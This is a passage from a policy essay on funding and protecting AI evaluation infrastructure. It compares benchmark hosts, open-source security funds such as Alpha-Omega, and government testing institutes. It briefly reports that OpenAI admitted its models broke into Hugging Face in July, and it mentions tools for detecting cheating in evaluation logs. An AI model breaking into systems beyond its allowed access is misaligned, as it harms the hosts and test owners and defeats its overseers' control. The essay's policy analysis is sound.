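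Small hosts are a weakest link when they hold copies of the same hidden test. If five hosts do, and each has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a year, the test has about a 23% chance of leaking. If each holds a different test, a breach exposes only one of the five. The average loss is then the same as with a single host that has a 5% chance of losing all five tests at once, but the chance of losing all five is tiny. That advantage shrinks if the hosts all run the same software, since one flaw could expose every test.

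Small hosts are also likely to spend less on security. If the business of the host that counted an expected loss of 4 were divided equally among five companies, each would have 0.8 at stake. If protecting a fifth of the material is as expensive as protecting all of it, the first dollar of spending saves each company only 80 cents, so none of them spends anything. The expected loss to everyone stays at 25, compared with a total cost of 13.5 under the single host. In practice, some security costs shrink with the size of the host, but others, such as a night shift to answer alarms, do not.

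Concentrating hosting therefore improves security but makes a failure more damaging. A dominant host can limit the damage by dividing its systems so that one stolen credential opens only a small part of them. Hugging Face's July intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets, which suggests that size alone does not determine how far a breach spreads. A large host is also the most likely to find a flaw in software that other hosts use and publish the repair. The repair is a best-shot good in Hirshleifer's sense, meaning that the best single effort determines how much everyone benefits, and small hosts get it free.

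### What happened when Papers with Code closed

Shared tools can also disappear because their owner stops running them. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018 to link machine-learning papers to their code. Its leaderboards showed who had the best score on each task, and researchers added the entries themselves. Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in December 2019, when it had more than 1,500 leaderboards, and closed it on July 24, 2025, according to Coursera.

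The public lost a working service when Papers with Code was retired. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) says that the leaderboards are gone and that the old address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face. Codesota wants to be the site's successor, so it has an interest in stressing the loss. But its *Papers with Code · API* (2026) also says that the last public copy of the data, including papers, methods, datasets and test results, is still on the software-sharing site GitHub, though nobody updates it.

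The day after the site closed, Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta to replace it. Almost a year later the leaderboards were still unfinished. In June 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face's open-source team said he was reviving the site, using AI agents to read papers and build leaderboards. He was checking the results himself. Work once done by a community of contributors was now done by one employee and his software, at a company that was already the largest host.

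None of this required a breach at Meta, so even a perfectly secure host can be a poor guarantee of continuity. The rescue was possible because Papers with Code had published its data under a licence that let anyone copy and build on it. A hidden test lacks that protection, so it is lost if its host closes and nobody else has the answers. If the host is careless with its old disks, the answers may leak after there is no one left to report it.

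### What contracts, insurance and standards could change

Several of these weaknesses could be reduced while the same companies still own the servers. The most direct way is for others to pay the host, by contract, to protect them. In the example, a host that raised its security spending from $1 million to $4 million would end up $1.8 million worse off, while everyone else would gain $6.3 million. The others could cover the host's loss and still be $4.5 million ahead. They would have to agree on who pays, which brings back the free-rider problem, but they would be sharing less than the full cost of security.

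A contract could also make the host liable for part of the damage. In the table, raising the loss the host counts from 4 to 9 achieves about 70% of the possible saving, which suggests that the host need not be liable for all the damage. People who publish a free benchmark have little power to demand such terms. A large laboratory or a foundation that pays for testing has more, and could insist that the terms cover the hidden test as well as its own files.

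Hosts already offer some of what a security contract would need. Arena gives customers of its paid service a written commitment on when they will receive their results, and a similar commitment could cover how soon a host must report a breach and hand over its access records. Grand Challenge advertises encrypted storage and specially secured machines for running submitted software. A contract could make such measures binding, with a penalty for failing to provide them. It could also require a host that closes to return hidden material to its authors and destroy its own copies. A spare copy kept elsewhere would guard against a sudden bankruptcy, but it would need protecting too.

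Insurance helps mainly by covering the penalties. Without insurance, a small host could not pay millions of dollars in compensation, so holding it liable may achieve little. But if the premium is the same however careful the host is, the host loses its reason to be careful. In the example, a fully insured host with such a premium would spend nothing on security. The premium has to fall when security improves, so the insurer must inspect the host's systems and roughly estimate the risk. Few past breaches resemble July's, so early premiums would be largely guesswork.

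A minimum security standard would instead rule out the weakest defences, whatever the host's own incentives. This suits hidden tests with copies in several places, but the cost depends heavily on the number of hosts. Requiring the single host in the example to spend $4 million would reduce the total cost to $9 million. Requiring the same of each of the five small hosts would cost $20 million and leave $5 million of expected loss. That total of $25 million is no better than having no security, although a leak would be less likely. Requiring each to spend about $1.2 million would lower the total to roughly $17 million.

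A sensible standard would therefore be stricter for a host that holds hidden answers than for one that only distributes public files. A university group could keep hosting its own leaderboard and public questions, and pay a more secure host to store the answer key.

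## The case for a pooled fund like those for open-source software

Many maintainers of harnesses and leaderboards have nothing to sell. A university group can't recover the cost of a security engineer from customers, and a big host has little reason to pay for software that runs on other people's machines. A pooled fund would give these maintainers grants and leave them in charge of their own tools.

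Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, has had funds of this kind since 2014. Free riding was severe there too, since nearly every company used the software but very few paid for it. The funds have run long enough to show some of what the money can buy.

### How two security failures brought in money

OpenSSL is a free library of code that websites and phones use to encrypt their connections. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that in early 2014 OpenSSL had no full-time developers, no policy for handling security flaws and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue estimated that this would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code.

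On April 7, 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys remotely. Between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable. Kerner reports in *More $ Less Heartbleed?* that the news brought the OpenSSL foundation $9,000 in donations. Its president, Steve Marquess, did not expect the donations to continue, and wrote that even if they did, they would be "nowhere near enough" to pay for the staff OpenSSL needed.

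Companies then pooled their money through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, announced on April 24. Nineteen companies agreed to an initial pool of almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*. The total had reached $5.4 million by the end of May, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). The backers included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Each contributor had a seat on the steering committee, which chose the projects with advice from a board of outside experts. The first grants went to OpenSSL and to two other widely used tools, one for logging in to remote machines and one for keeping computers' clocks in step. The Initiative did not disclose how much each project received,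 according to eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*.

For OpenSSL, the money paid for two full-time developers, an audit of the code and the team's first meeting in 15 years. Other donations paid for two more developers. Walden found that by the end of 2016, the number of monthly code changes had tripled and the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. The code also became simpler and more consistent, and most of these gains still held when the study ended in 2019.

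It is hard to tell how much of this the money achieved, because Walden compared OpenSSL with its own past, and Heartbleed brought in volunteers and outside researchers at the same time as the grants. The records give the method of discovery for 16 of the vulnerabilities, and in every case it was fuzz testing, in which a program bombards software with malformed input. Nine of the 16 came from a free service run by Google. The records attribute just one vulnerability to the paid audit team. But someone has to fix what the testers find, and OpenSSL had no full-time staff to do it before the grants.

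The next big failure was Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a free tool that a huge number of Java programs use to record their activity. The cleanup took around 10% of a year's corporate security effort, according to *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. OpenSSF then drew up a ten-point plan, and Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged more than $30 million towards it, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*.

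OpenSSF had already raised $10 million from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other members two months before Log4Shell became public (Linux Foundation, *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments*, 2021). But Log4Shell appears to have made donors more generous, and one of the most useful funds for comparison with AI evaluation began shortly afterwards.

### What Alpha-Omega pays for

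That fund is Alpha-Omega, which Google and Microsoft started in February 2022 with a joint grant of $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) later added $2.5 million. The fund granted just over $2.8 million in 2023, according to the *Alpha Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024). Its grants rose to nearly $4.5 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025.

Much of Alpha-Omega's funding pays for security staff. An early commitment of $800,000, split equally between the Python Software Foundation and the Eclipse Foundation, created security posts at both. By 2024 Alpha-Omega was helping to staff security teams at ten organisations, according to its *Alpha Omega Annual Report 2024* (2025). It also pays for audits by outside specialists. Alpha-Omega reports that one series of audits led to more than 100 fixes across eight projects in two years, though only 11 of the faults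 were of high or critical severity.

Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* sets out a three-month cycle for grants. In the first month, a project submits a short form. In the second, an Alpha-Omega staff member helps promising applicants write a full proposal, which has to explain why the software is critical, what the grant would change and how the applicant would measure success. Alpha-Omega decides and pays in the third month. It used to take applications at any time, but found that this made waiting times unpredictable and spread the money unevenly.

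To identify critical projects, Alpha-Omega planned to use the work of an OpenSSF group that combined several rankings, including a Harvard census of widely used open-source code. According to InfoQ (2022), that group calls a project critical if an accidental flaw or a deliberate takeover could do especially large damage. A fund for evaluation would need its own ranking. Download counts would be a poor basis for it, because a test server with few users may hold the only copy of an answer key on which hundreds of published scores depend.

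Alpha-Omega's recipients have to publish a monthly report, attend monthly meetings with other recipients and write public accounts of the work at its beginning, middle and end. The agreements contain few deadlines or fixed targets, but Alpha-Omega can refuse to renew a grant if the recipient makes too little progress. This arrangement keeps paperwork down for small teams, but it means that most of the evidence of success comes from recipients who want further funding. An evaluation fund could reduce this problem cheaply by paying an outside tester to attack a sample of the funded tools before and after each grant.

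In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. AI models had become so good at finding flaws that maintainers could not keep up with the reports. Several donors build such models, so they were helping to pay for a burden their own products had increased. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement (2026) that grants alone would not solve the problem and that maintainers also needed practical help sorting reports.

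Alpha-Omega began to provide more of this help in May, through its Security Engineers in Residence. Each engineer works for an organisation that maintains a family of software, such as the Rust programming language or the publishing system Drupal, and Alpha-Omega's grant covers the cost. The engineers check whether reported flaws are real, help write fixes and respond to emergencies. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, 26 of them work across 11 such families, and the fund has extended the original six-month programme by six months.

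Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will have validated, sorted or repaired about 7,300 findings in six months, or about 11 a week for each engineer. The projection is extrapolated from unaudited two-week surveys, and the total may include reports that needed only a quick look. Drupal's count of its advisories is firmer. It issued 256 in the five months from June 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years.

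The number of advisories does not reliably show how safe software is, however. OpenSSL averaged four reported vulnerabilities a year before Heartbleed and about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, when it was improving quickly. Walden concludes that a count may be low only because nobody is looking. Likewise, the first successes of a fund for evaluation might look like a run of bad news about leaked answers and faulty harnesses.

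### Package registries, the closest parallel

A package registry, such as PyPI for the Python programming language, is an online service that stores ready-made pieces of software for other people's programs to download automatically. Benchmark repositories do a similar job for test data. Both accept files from strangers and give them away for free, and an intruder in either can reach many users at once. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that registries had to deal with 1.8 million malicious packages in the first part of 2026, and that many registries have a staff of just two or three.

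Alpha-Omega has paid for security staff, development and audits at registries since 2022. Its *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) records that one recipient, the Eclipse Foundation, dealt with a vulnerability that quarter in Open VSX, its registry of add-ons for programming tools.

By then the registries had concluded that they could not operate on grants and donations. In September 2025 eight organisations, including the operators of several large registries and Alpha-Omega itself, published the open letter *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). They wrote that a few benefactors covered most of the cost while the great majority of large commercial users contributed nothing, and that some companies used the registries as a free delivery service for their own paid products. They proposed asking commercial users to pay in proportion to their use, selling faster or more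 reliable service to heavy users, and charging for extras such as usage statistics. Individuals would keep free access.

In a sequel in May 2026, the signatories wrote that the registries expected to serve more than 10 trillion downloads that year, or over a billion an hour, with AI coding agents adding to the demand. Donations were not growing with use, so the signatories called for commercial users to become "paying customers". The registries had also formed a working group to develop funding models, share information about attacks and agree on common terms, according to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports the JavaScript language.

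The companies on OpenSSF's governing board replied in September that they intended to become such customers. They accepted that downloads were growing by 30% to 50% a year while funding stayed flat. At those rates, the money available per download halves roughly every two years. This was only a statement of intent, but it was a notable change for companies that had been getting the service for free.

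Despite this history, in which even a grant-maker endorsed the move away from grants, a pooled fund could work for evaluation tools because their costs differ from those of registries. A registry's costs rise with every download, so grants are a poor way to fund it. A text benchmark like GAIA adds very little to its host's costs, and evaluators mostly pay for their own computing. Evaluation mainly lacks people to maintain harnesses, watch servers and answer alarms, and Alpha-Omega's experience suggests that grants can pay for them.

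The value of a grant also depends on who owns the host. PyPI belongs to a nonprofit, while npm, the JavaScript registry, belongs to a company, GitHub. Hugging Face is more like npm because it already has paying customers, so a grant for its general security could replace money it would have spent anyway. A fund would do more good by paying for protection that the host's customers don't need, such as extra monitoring of a free hidden test, or by supporting a university's test server.

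### What carries over to evaluation

The security staffing, audits and emergency response that open-source funds provide would work for AI evaluation with little change. An evaluation harness is ordinary software, often with open code, so an auditor can examine it as they would OpenSSL. An engineer in residence could check backups and credentials for several leaderboards, prepare them for an attack, and still have time for routine repairs.

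A shared response team could especially help small hosts. Few university groups could bring in forensic specialists at short notice, as Hugging Face did in July. The Linux Foundation set up such a team, Akrites, for open-source software in June 2026, with seed money from Alpha-Omega and staff and funding from companies including Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase and OpenAI. Akrites receives reports of flaws, works on repairs with the maintainers and keeps the details confidential until users can protect themselves. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will take on the job itself, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Evaluation could use a similar last resort for benchmarks whose authors have moved on.

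In July, the US government launched a related programme, Gold Eagle, to collect reports of vulnerabilities and speed up repairs. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, notes that it relies on existing federal powers and resources. Gold Eagle and Akrites could both help a host repair a flaw in its software, but they have no obvious way to restore a test whose answers have leaked.

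The comparison with open source fails for tests with hidden answers. Volunteers may find faults in open code that the fund never paid anyone to look for, because anyone can inspect it, but very few people can inspect a hidden answer key without defeating its purpose. Akrites also keeps secrets, but only until a repair is ready, whereas an answer key has to stay secret for as long as the test is in use. When someone repairs a flaw in a library, every user can install the new version, but a leaked test can only be replaced, which means writing new questions and losing comparability with old scores.

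Alpha-Omega's rules would also exclude some of the material most in need of protection. Alpha-Omega requires every project to use an open-source licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The table shows which of the main evaluation tools meet this requirement.

| Shared tool | Could it qualify under Alpha-Omega's licence rule? | What a grant could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Yes, if its code is open | Audits, repairs and an engineer to handle reports |
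| Public benchmark | Its code could; its questions may have a licence meant for data | Checks for hostile files and altered answers |
| Test server | Only if its software is open | Monitoring, backups and staff on call |
| Hidden answers | No, because an open licence would let anyone share them | Secure storage and records of who has had access |

An evaluation fund could instead require recipients to make their software open source and publish their security procedures, but let them keep the test material private. Recipients would also need to be careful in their monthly public reports, since details of a weakness in a test server could help an attacker. They could send such details to the fund in confidence and publish them after fixing the problem.

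Evaluation also has far fewer natural donors. OpenSSF had 117 member organisations in 2025 (OpenSSF, 2026), because almost every large company runs open-source software and can suffer directly when it fails. A $5 million fund split equally would cost each of those members about $43,000, but it would cost each of the 20 laboratories in the earlier example $250,000. Banks and other big buyers of AI also rely on test scores and could join, but a misleading score threatens them less directly than a flaw in the software they run.

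In a small group of donors, members can more easily see who isn't paying, but the leading donors would probably be the companies whose models the tools rank. An AI developer might gain from a benchmark that favors its model, whereas a software company gains nothing from a flaw in OpenSSL. It would therefore be risky to give each contributor a committee seat, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative did. Donors could instead set the total budget and let people with no model on the leaderboard choose the recipients.

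### Whether such a fund already exists

Alpha-Omega has engineers in residence at 11 software families, none of which is a benchmark repository, a leaderboard or a harness. Of the fund's known grants, the closest to AI evaluation paid for an audit of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, according to Alpha-Omega's announcement. Some evaluators benefit because they use vLLM to run open-weight models, but the audit did not cover tests or scoring. OpenSSF also has groups working on where AI models come from and whether anyone has tampered with them, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones*. These problems are related to securing evaluations, but solving them would not keep a test's answer key secret.

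Open-source security funding also gives evaluation some indirect protection. Many harnesses are written in Python and distributed through PyPI, so the security staff that Alpha-Omega pays for at the Python Software Foundation help keep those downloads safe. The foundation grants behind the Princeton team's harness supported a single research project, whereas a pooled fund would have a standing budget and compare the needs of many tools. A smaller pooled fund for evaluation may exist, but the big open-source security funds have not yet announced a programme for it.

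The quickest way to start a pooled fund would be to add a programme to Alpha-Omega, which already has staff, a grants process and several AI companies among its donors. Alpha-Omega would have to relax its licence rule for hidden tests and find reviewers who understand benchmarks. A separate fund could write its own rules, but it would spend part of its small budget on administration.

### Donors who arrive late and can leave

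The most common complaint about voluntary funds is that they depend on disasters. The Linux Foundation created the Core Infrastructure Initiative to end what its director, Jim Zemlin, called "reactive, crisis-driven responses" (Linux Foundation, 2014). Seven years later, pledges of more than $30 million came only after Log4Shell. If evaluation follows this pattern, the period after the Hugging Face break-in is the best time to ask for money, and interest will fade if nothing similar happens for a few years.

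A standing fund can at least spread the money raised after a crisis over the quieter years that follow. Alpha-Omega's yearly grants roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Google, Microsoft and AWS were still contributing in 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and others had joined them by then. This is a better record than that of OpenSSL's appeal for donations, but it is short and comes from a period when the big technology companies had plenty of money.

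Donors can still leave. If seven companies contribute equally and one withdraws, the fund loses about 14% of its income, and the other six may reconsider their own contributions. Short grants pass this uncertainty on to the maintainers. A security engineer with a six-month contract may start looking for another job after four months, and a replacement would need time to learn the system. The organisation behind the Erlang programming language, which hosts some of Alpha-Omega's engineers, has warned that the work needs sustained funding.

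Multi-year pledges with staggered end dates would make a sudden collapse less likely, as would a reserve large enough to cover a year of grants. An endowment would go further but would be expensive. If the fund could safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, giving away $5 million annually would require $125 million, ten times the March 2026 donation.

A fund should count donated credits separately from cash. Anthropic says it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations as part of Project Glasswing, its programme to find flaws in important software. Credits are valuable to evaluators, who need to run expensive models, and they cost the donor less than their list price. But they can't pay the wages of security staff who respond to alarms at night, so a budget that combined them with cash would look much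 bigger than the amount available for those staff.

A more radical criticism is that voluntary giving has failed and companies should be forced to pay. Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, points out that about 60% of open-source maintainers were unpaid in 2021, and surveys in 2023 and 2024 found the same share. Companies that tried to charge through stricter licences, such as Elastic and Redis, lost users to free copies of their own software and later returned to open licences. Seldo, who spent five years at npm, proposes that registries charge companies for access and automatically pass part of the money to maintainers. Companies already pay for services there, and a reliable global service is much harder to copy than code.

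A benchmark repository could do the same by giving benchmark authors a share of what its business customers pay. The income would be steadier than donations, and no committee would have to choose the recipients. But an automatic formula would probably be based on downloads, so most of the money would go to popular public benchmarks, including some that are too easy or too contaminated to be useful. Little would reach a rarely downloaded test server or an audit that benefits everyone. Fees could cover routine maintenance, leaving a fund to pay for security work that no formula would reward. Seldo's plan also relies on the host's cooperation, unlike a compulsory levy on AI developers.

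Taxes offer another way to avoid relying on goodwill. Germany's federal government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, to pay for maintenance and security work on open-source software that the economy depends on. German companies can't opt out of the taxes that fund it, although foreign companies get the benefits for free. The money still isn't guaranteed, because a government can cut a budget just as a company can end a donation. A similar agency could support universities' harnesses and test servers without taking them over, and the maintainers would still decide who may use a hidden test.

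## The case for government testing institutes

Besides paying maintainers, a government can employ its own testers, keep hidden questions in secure buildings and publish scores that no developer has paid for. Taxes deal with free riding because companies cannot decline to pay them. In the 20-laboratory example, a government could spend the $5 million on protecting the test and save the group $20 million without having to persuade any laboratory to contribute.

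Countries can still free ride on each other. If ten countries had two of the laboratories each, each government would save its own companies at most $2 million and might wait for another to pay. A country with eight of the laboratories would save them $8 million and come out ahead even if it paid alone. A few countries have most of the leading AI developers, and their governments use test scores too, so at least one of these governments is likely to find the spending worthwhile.

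Governments can also hold tests that are too dangerous to publish. A question that checks whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon may itself contain information that would help them. Government laboratories have staff with security clearances, and people who leak classified material can go to prison. Developers also trust government testers with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. NIST (2026) said in May that developers frequently give CAISI such models, and announced new agreements that allow testing in classified settings. A tester who accepts one of these models also takes on the risk that OpenAI failed to control in July.

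A public institute answers to voters, most of whom don't care which company's model ranks first. Legislators can question its director in public and change its budget, whereas a hosting company answers to its owners and a fund to its donors. But voters can't judge classified tests, so the more an institute emphasizes its ability to keep secrets, the weaker its claim to be accountable.

### Four jobs for a public institute

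People who call for a government institute may want it to do quite different jobs. An institute can run tests, maintain tools that others use, safeguard hidden tests, or pay other organisations to do any of these.

| Job | Example | What others lose if the institute stops |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The joint UK–US assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 | An outside check on developers' own results |
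| Maintaining shared tools | UK AISI's harness, Inspect | Repairs and updates, though the existing code remains available |
| Holding hidden tests | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | The whole test, unless someone else has a copy |
| Funding others | UK AISI's research grants | Income, though the tools stay with their owners |

An institute can be good at one of these jobs and poorly suited to another. Maintaining a harness requires patient engineers, but they don't need security clearance. Holding a hidden test requires secure computers and fair rules on access, but the custodian does not need to judge which models are dangerous.

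*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes four ways to develop a test: the government develops it itself, works with a contractor, pays a third party through a grant, or leaves the work to AI companies. The paper recommends choosing separately for each test, by asking first who is able to develop it and then which of those candidates is suitable. An AI company may know most about its own model, for example, but has a conflict of interest in assessing it. By this reasoning, a government should write a test that draws on secret weapons research, while a grant to a university would be enough for a test of general office work.

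### What the British and American institutes do

UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its best-known contribution to the shared tools is Inspect, which anyone can use for free. Hugging Face's "verified" badge depends on Inspect, so British taxpayers are supporting part of an American company's leaderboard system. UK AISI is also giving out more than £15 million in grants, but these are for research on reducing AI's risks, so a leaderboard that needs a security engineer at night might not qualify.

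The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that President Trump later ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and that NASA was rushing to carry out the order by October 2026. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI remains the more useful name because most documents about the institute's budget and powers predate the change.

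According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, compares American models with those of rival countries, and helps write guidelines. This broad mandate does not mention hosting benchmarks or maintaining software for other evaluators. CAISI has built useful tools for its own work, such as one for finding cheating in its logs, but none is as widely used as Inspect.

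Another part of NIST, its Information Technology Laboratory, started a programme in July 2026 that tests volunteers' models on hidden data inside a closed environment, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part and compare their results with others' on the same data (NIST, 2026). The programme is close to what a public custodian of GAIA's answers would run, though it doesn't yet cover agents that browse the web.

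NIST has relevant experience. Its duties include keeping the national standards of measurement, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a budget hearing. But a hidden test needs stricter protection than a physical standard such as the kilogram, because the test becomes useless once AI developers learn what is in it.

CAISI has also tried the contractor arrangement. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test developed with CAISI that has 600 questions about chemical procedures with both beneficial and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale provided experts to write the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge to check them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time; the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question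 might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models adapt to widely distributed ones. He offered to build more such tests "over and over again" in any field the government wants. Using Scale could be much quicker than hiring chemists as civil servants, but the company has a commercial interest in the arrangement and is partly owned by Meta. The government would still have its own test after the partnership ended only if its agreement with Scale gave it a copy of the questions and the right to use them.

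### What an institute costs

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress's explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its resources for 2026 to about $15 million.

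The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has worked out what CAISI would need. It collected the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI and sorted them into four groups. It then estimated the staff needed for each group by talking to people at evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at comparable bodies such as UK AISI. IFP put the cost of each employee at about $350,000, which is the top of the standard federal pay scale ($195,200) multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs.

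IFP did this for two versions of CAISI. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and hold meetings with industry twice a year, but it would have to leave many secondary tasks undone. An equipped centre could do everything on the list for $84 million. Its four groups of tasks come to $52 million:

- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
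- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run tests and follow developments in AI
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries

The rest pays for leadership and support staff, a 10% allowance for overheads, outside contracts and grants, and computing. IFP set contracts and grants at 10% of the cost of staff and overheads, and computing at 8%, which works out to about $7 million and just under $6 million of the $84 million total.

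The computing estimate looks low, since OpenAI may have used more than that just to investigate the July break-in. GAIA's history also suggests that tests need major updates sooner than IFP assumes, because one system had nearly mastered it within three years of its release. IFP expects most tests to run for many years before such updates, so that engineers can move to other work once they have built them. An institute that had to replace its tests every two or three years would need to keep those engineers. None of the four groups is devoted to maintaining tools for outsiders, so the full $84 million could still leave university test servers without support.

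The table puts IFP's estimates beside the other figures under discussion.

| Amount per year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress gave CAISI for 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | What a bill in the House would authorise |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre |
| $27 million | The White House's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre |
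| £66 million | UK AISI's funding |
| $100 million | What Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff. It also notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their recent models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since CAISI may report its most serious findings in private, but it suggests that outsiders get more from UK AISI.

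OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte, a California Republican, said the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per US resident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

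NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million, which would nearly triple CAISI's regular budget, and 34 new posts on top of the 93 in NIST's existing AI work. It would also cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although about two-thirds of this cut comes from the end of one-off projects that Congress had added. Even as CAISI grows, it may find it harder to get help from the rest of NIST, including the cybersecurity staff, whose budget would also fall.

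Taxes overcome free riding only after legislators agree to spend them. Congress had not settled the matter when the fiscal year began on October 1, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12. Such delays are common in Washington, but they make it hard to promise an engineer a job or a university several years of support.

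### The June order and the halt to publication

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that moved some of the most sensitive testing away from CAISI. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026).

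A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight within the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. The pause was an odd reversal, because only two months earlier the White House had requested $5 million in its budget for CAISI to research frontier models and publish its evaluations.

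Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, protested on June 26. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help researchers and other evaluators, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI did publish more model assessments, including one in July of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the break-in, and a later one of its successor, GLM-5.3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute published on July 23, includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a complete attack. CAISI also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing.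 Its latest publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

All three of the models assessed after the order are Chinese. The order can't be the whole explanation, because the assessments CAISI published the previous year were also of models from a Chinese company, DeepSeek. The last evaluation of an American developer's model on NIST's news page appears to be a joint test with the British from when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The public therefore knows a good deal about the US government's view of its rivals' models but very little about its view of the models most Americans use. Each report may be accurate, but together they are a poor basis for choosing between American and Chinese products.

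The government has also kept the testing rules secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported no change by early November. The government has good reasons to hide test questions about hacking, but it seems to have less reason to hide which agency tests a model, what happens if the model exceeds a threshold, or how a developer can challenge the result.

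A classified test also needs someone outside the agency to look for mistakes. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict outside work. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors but might struggle to resist political pressure.

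### What a law would protect

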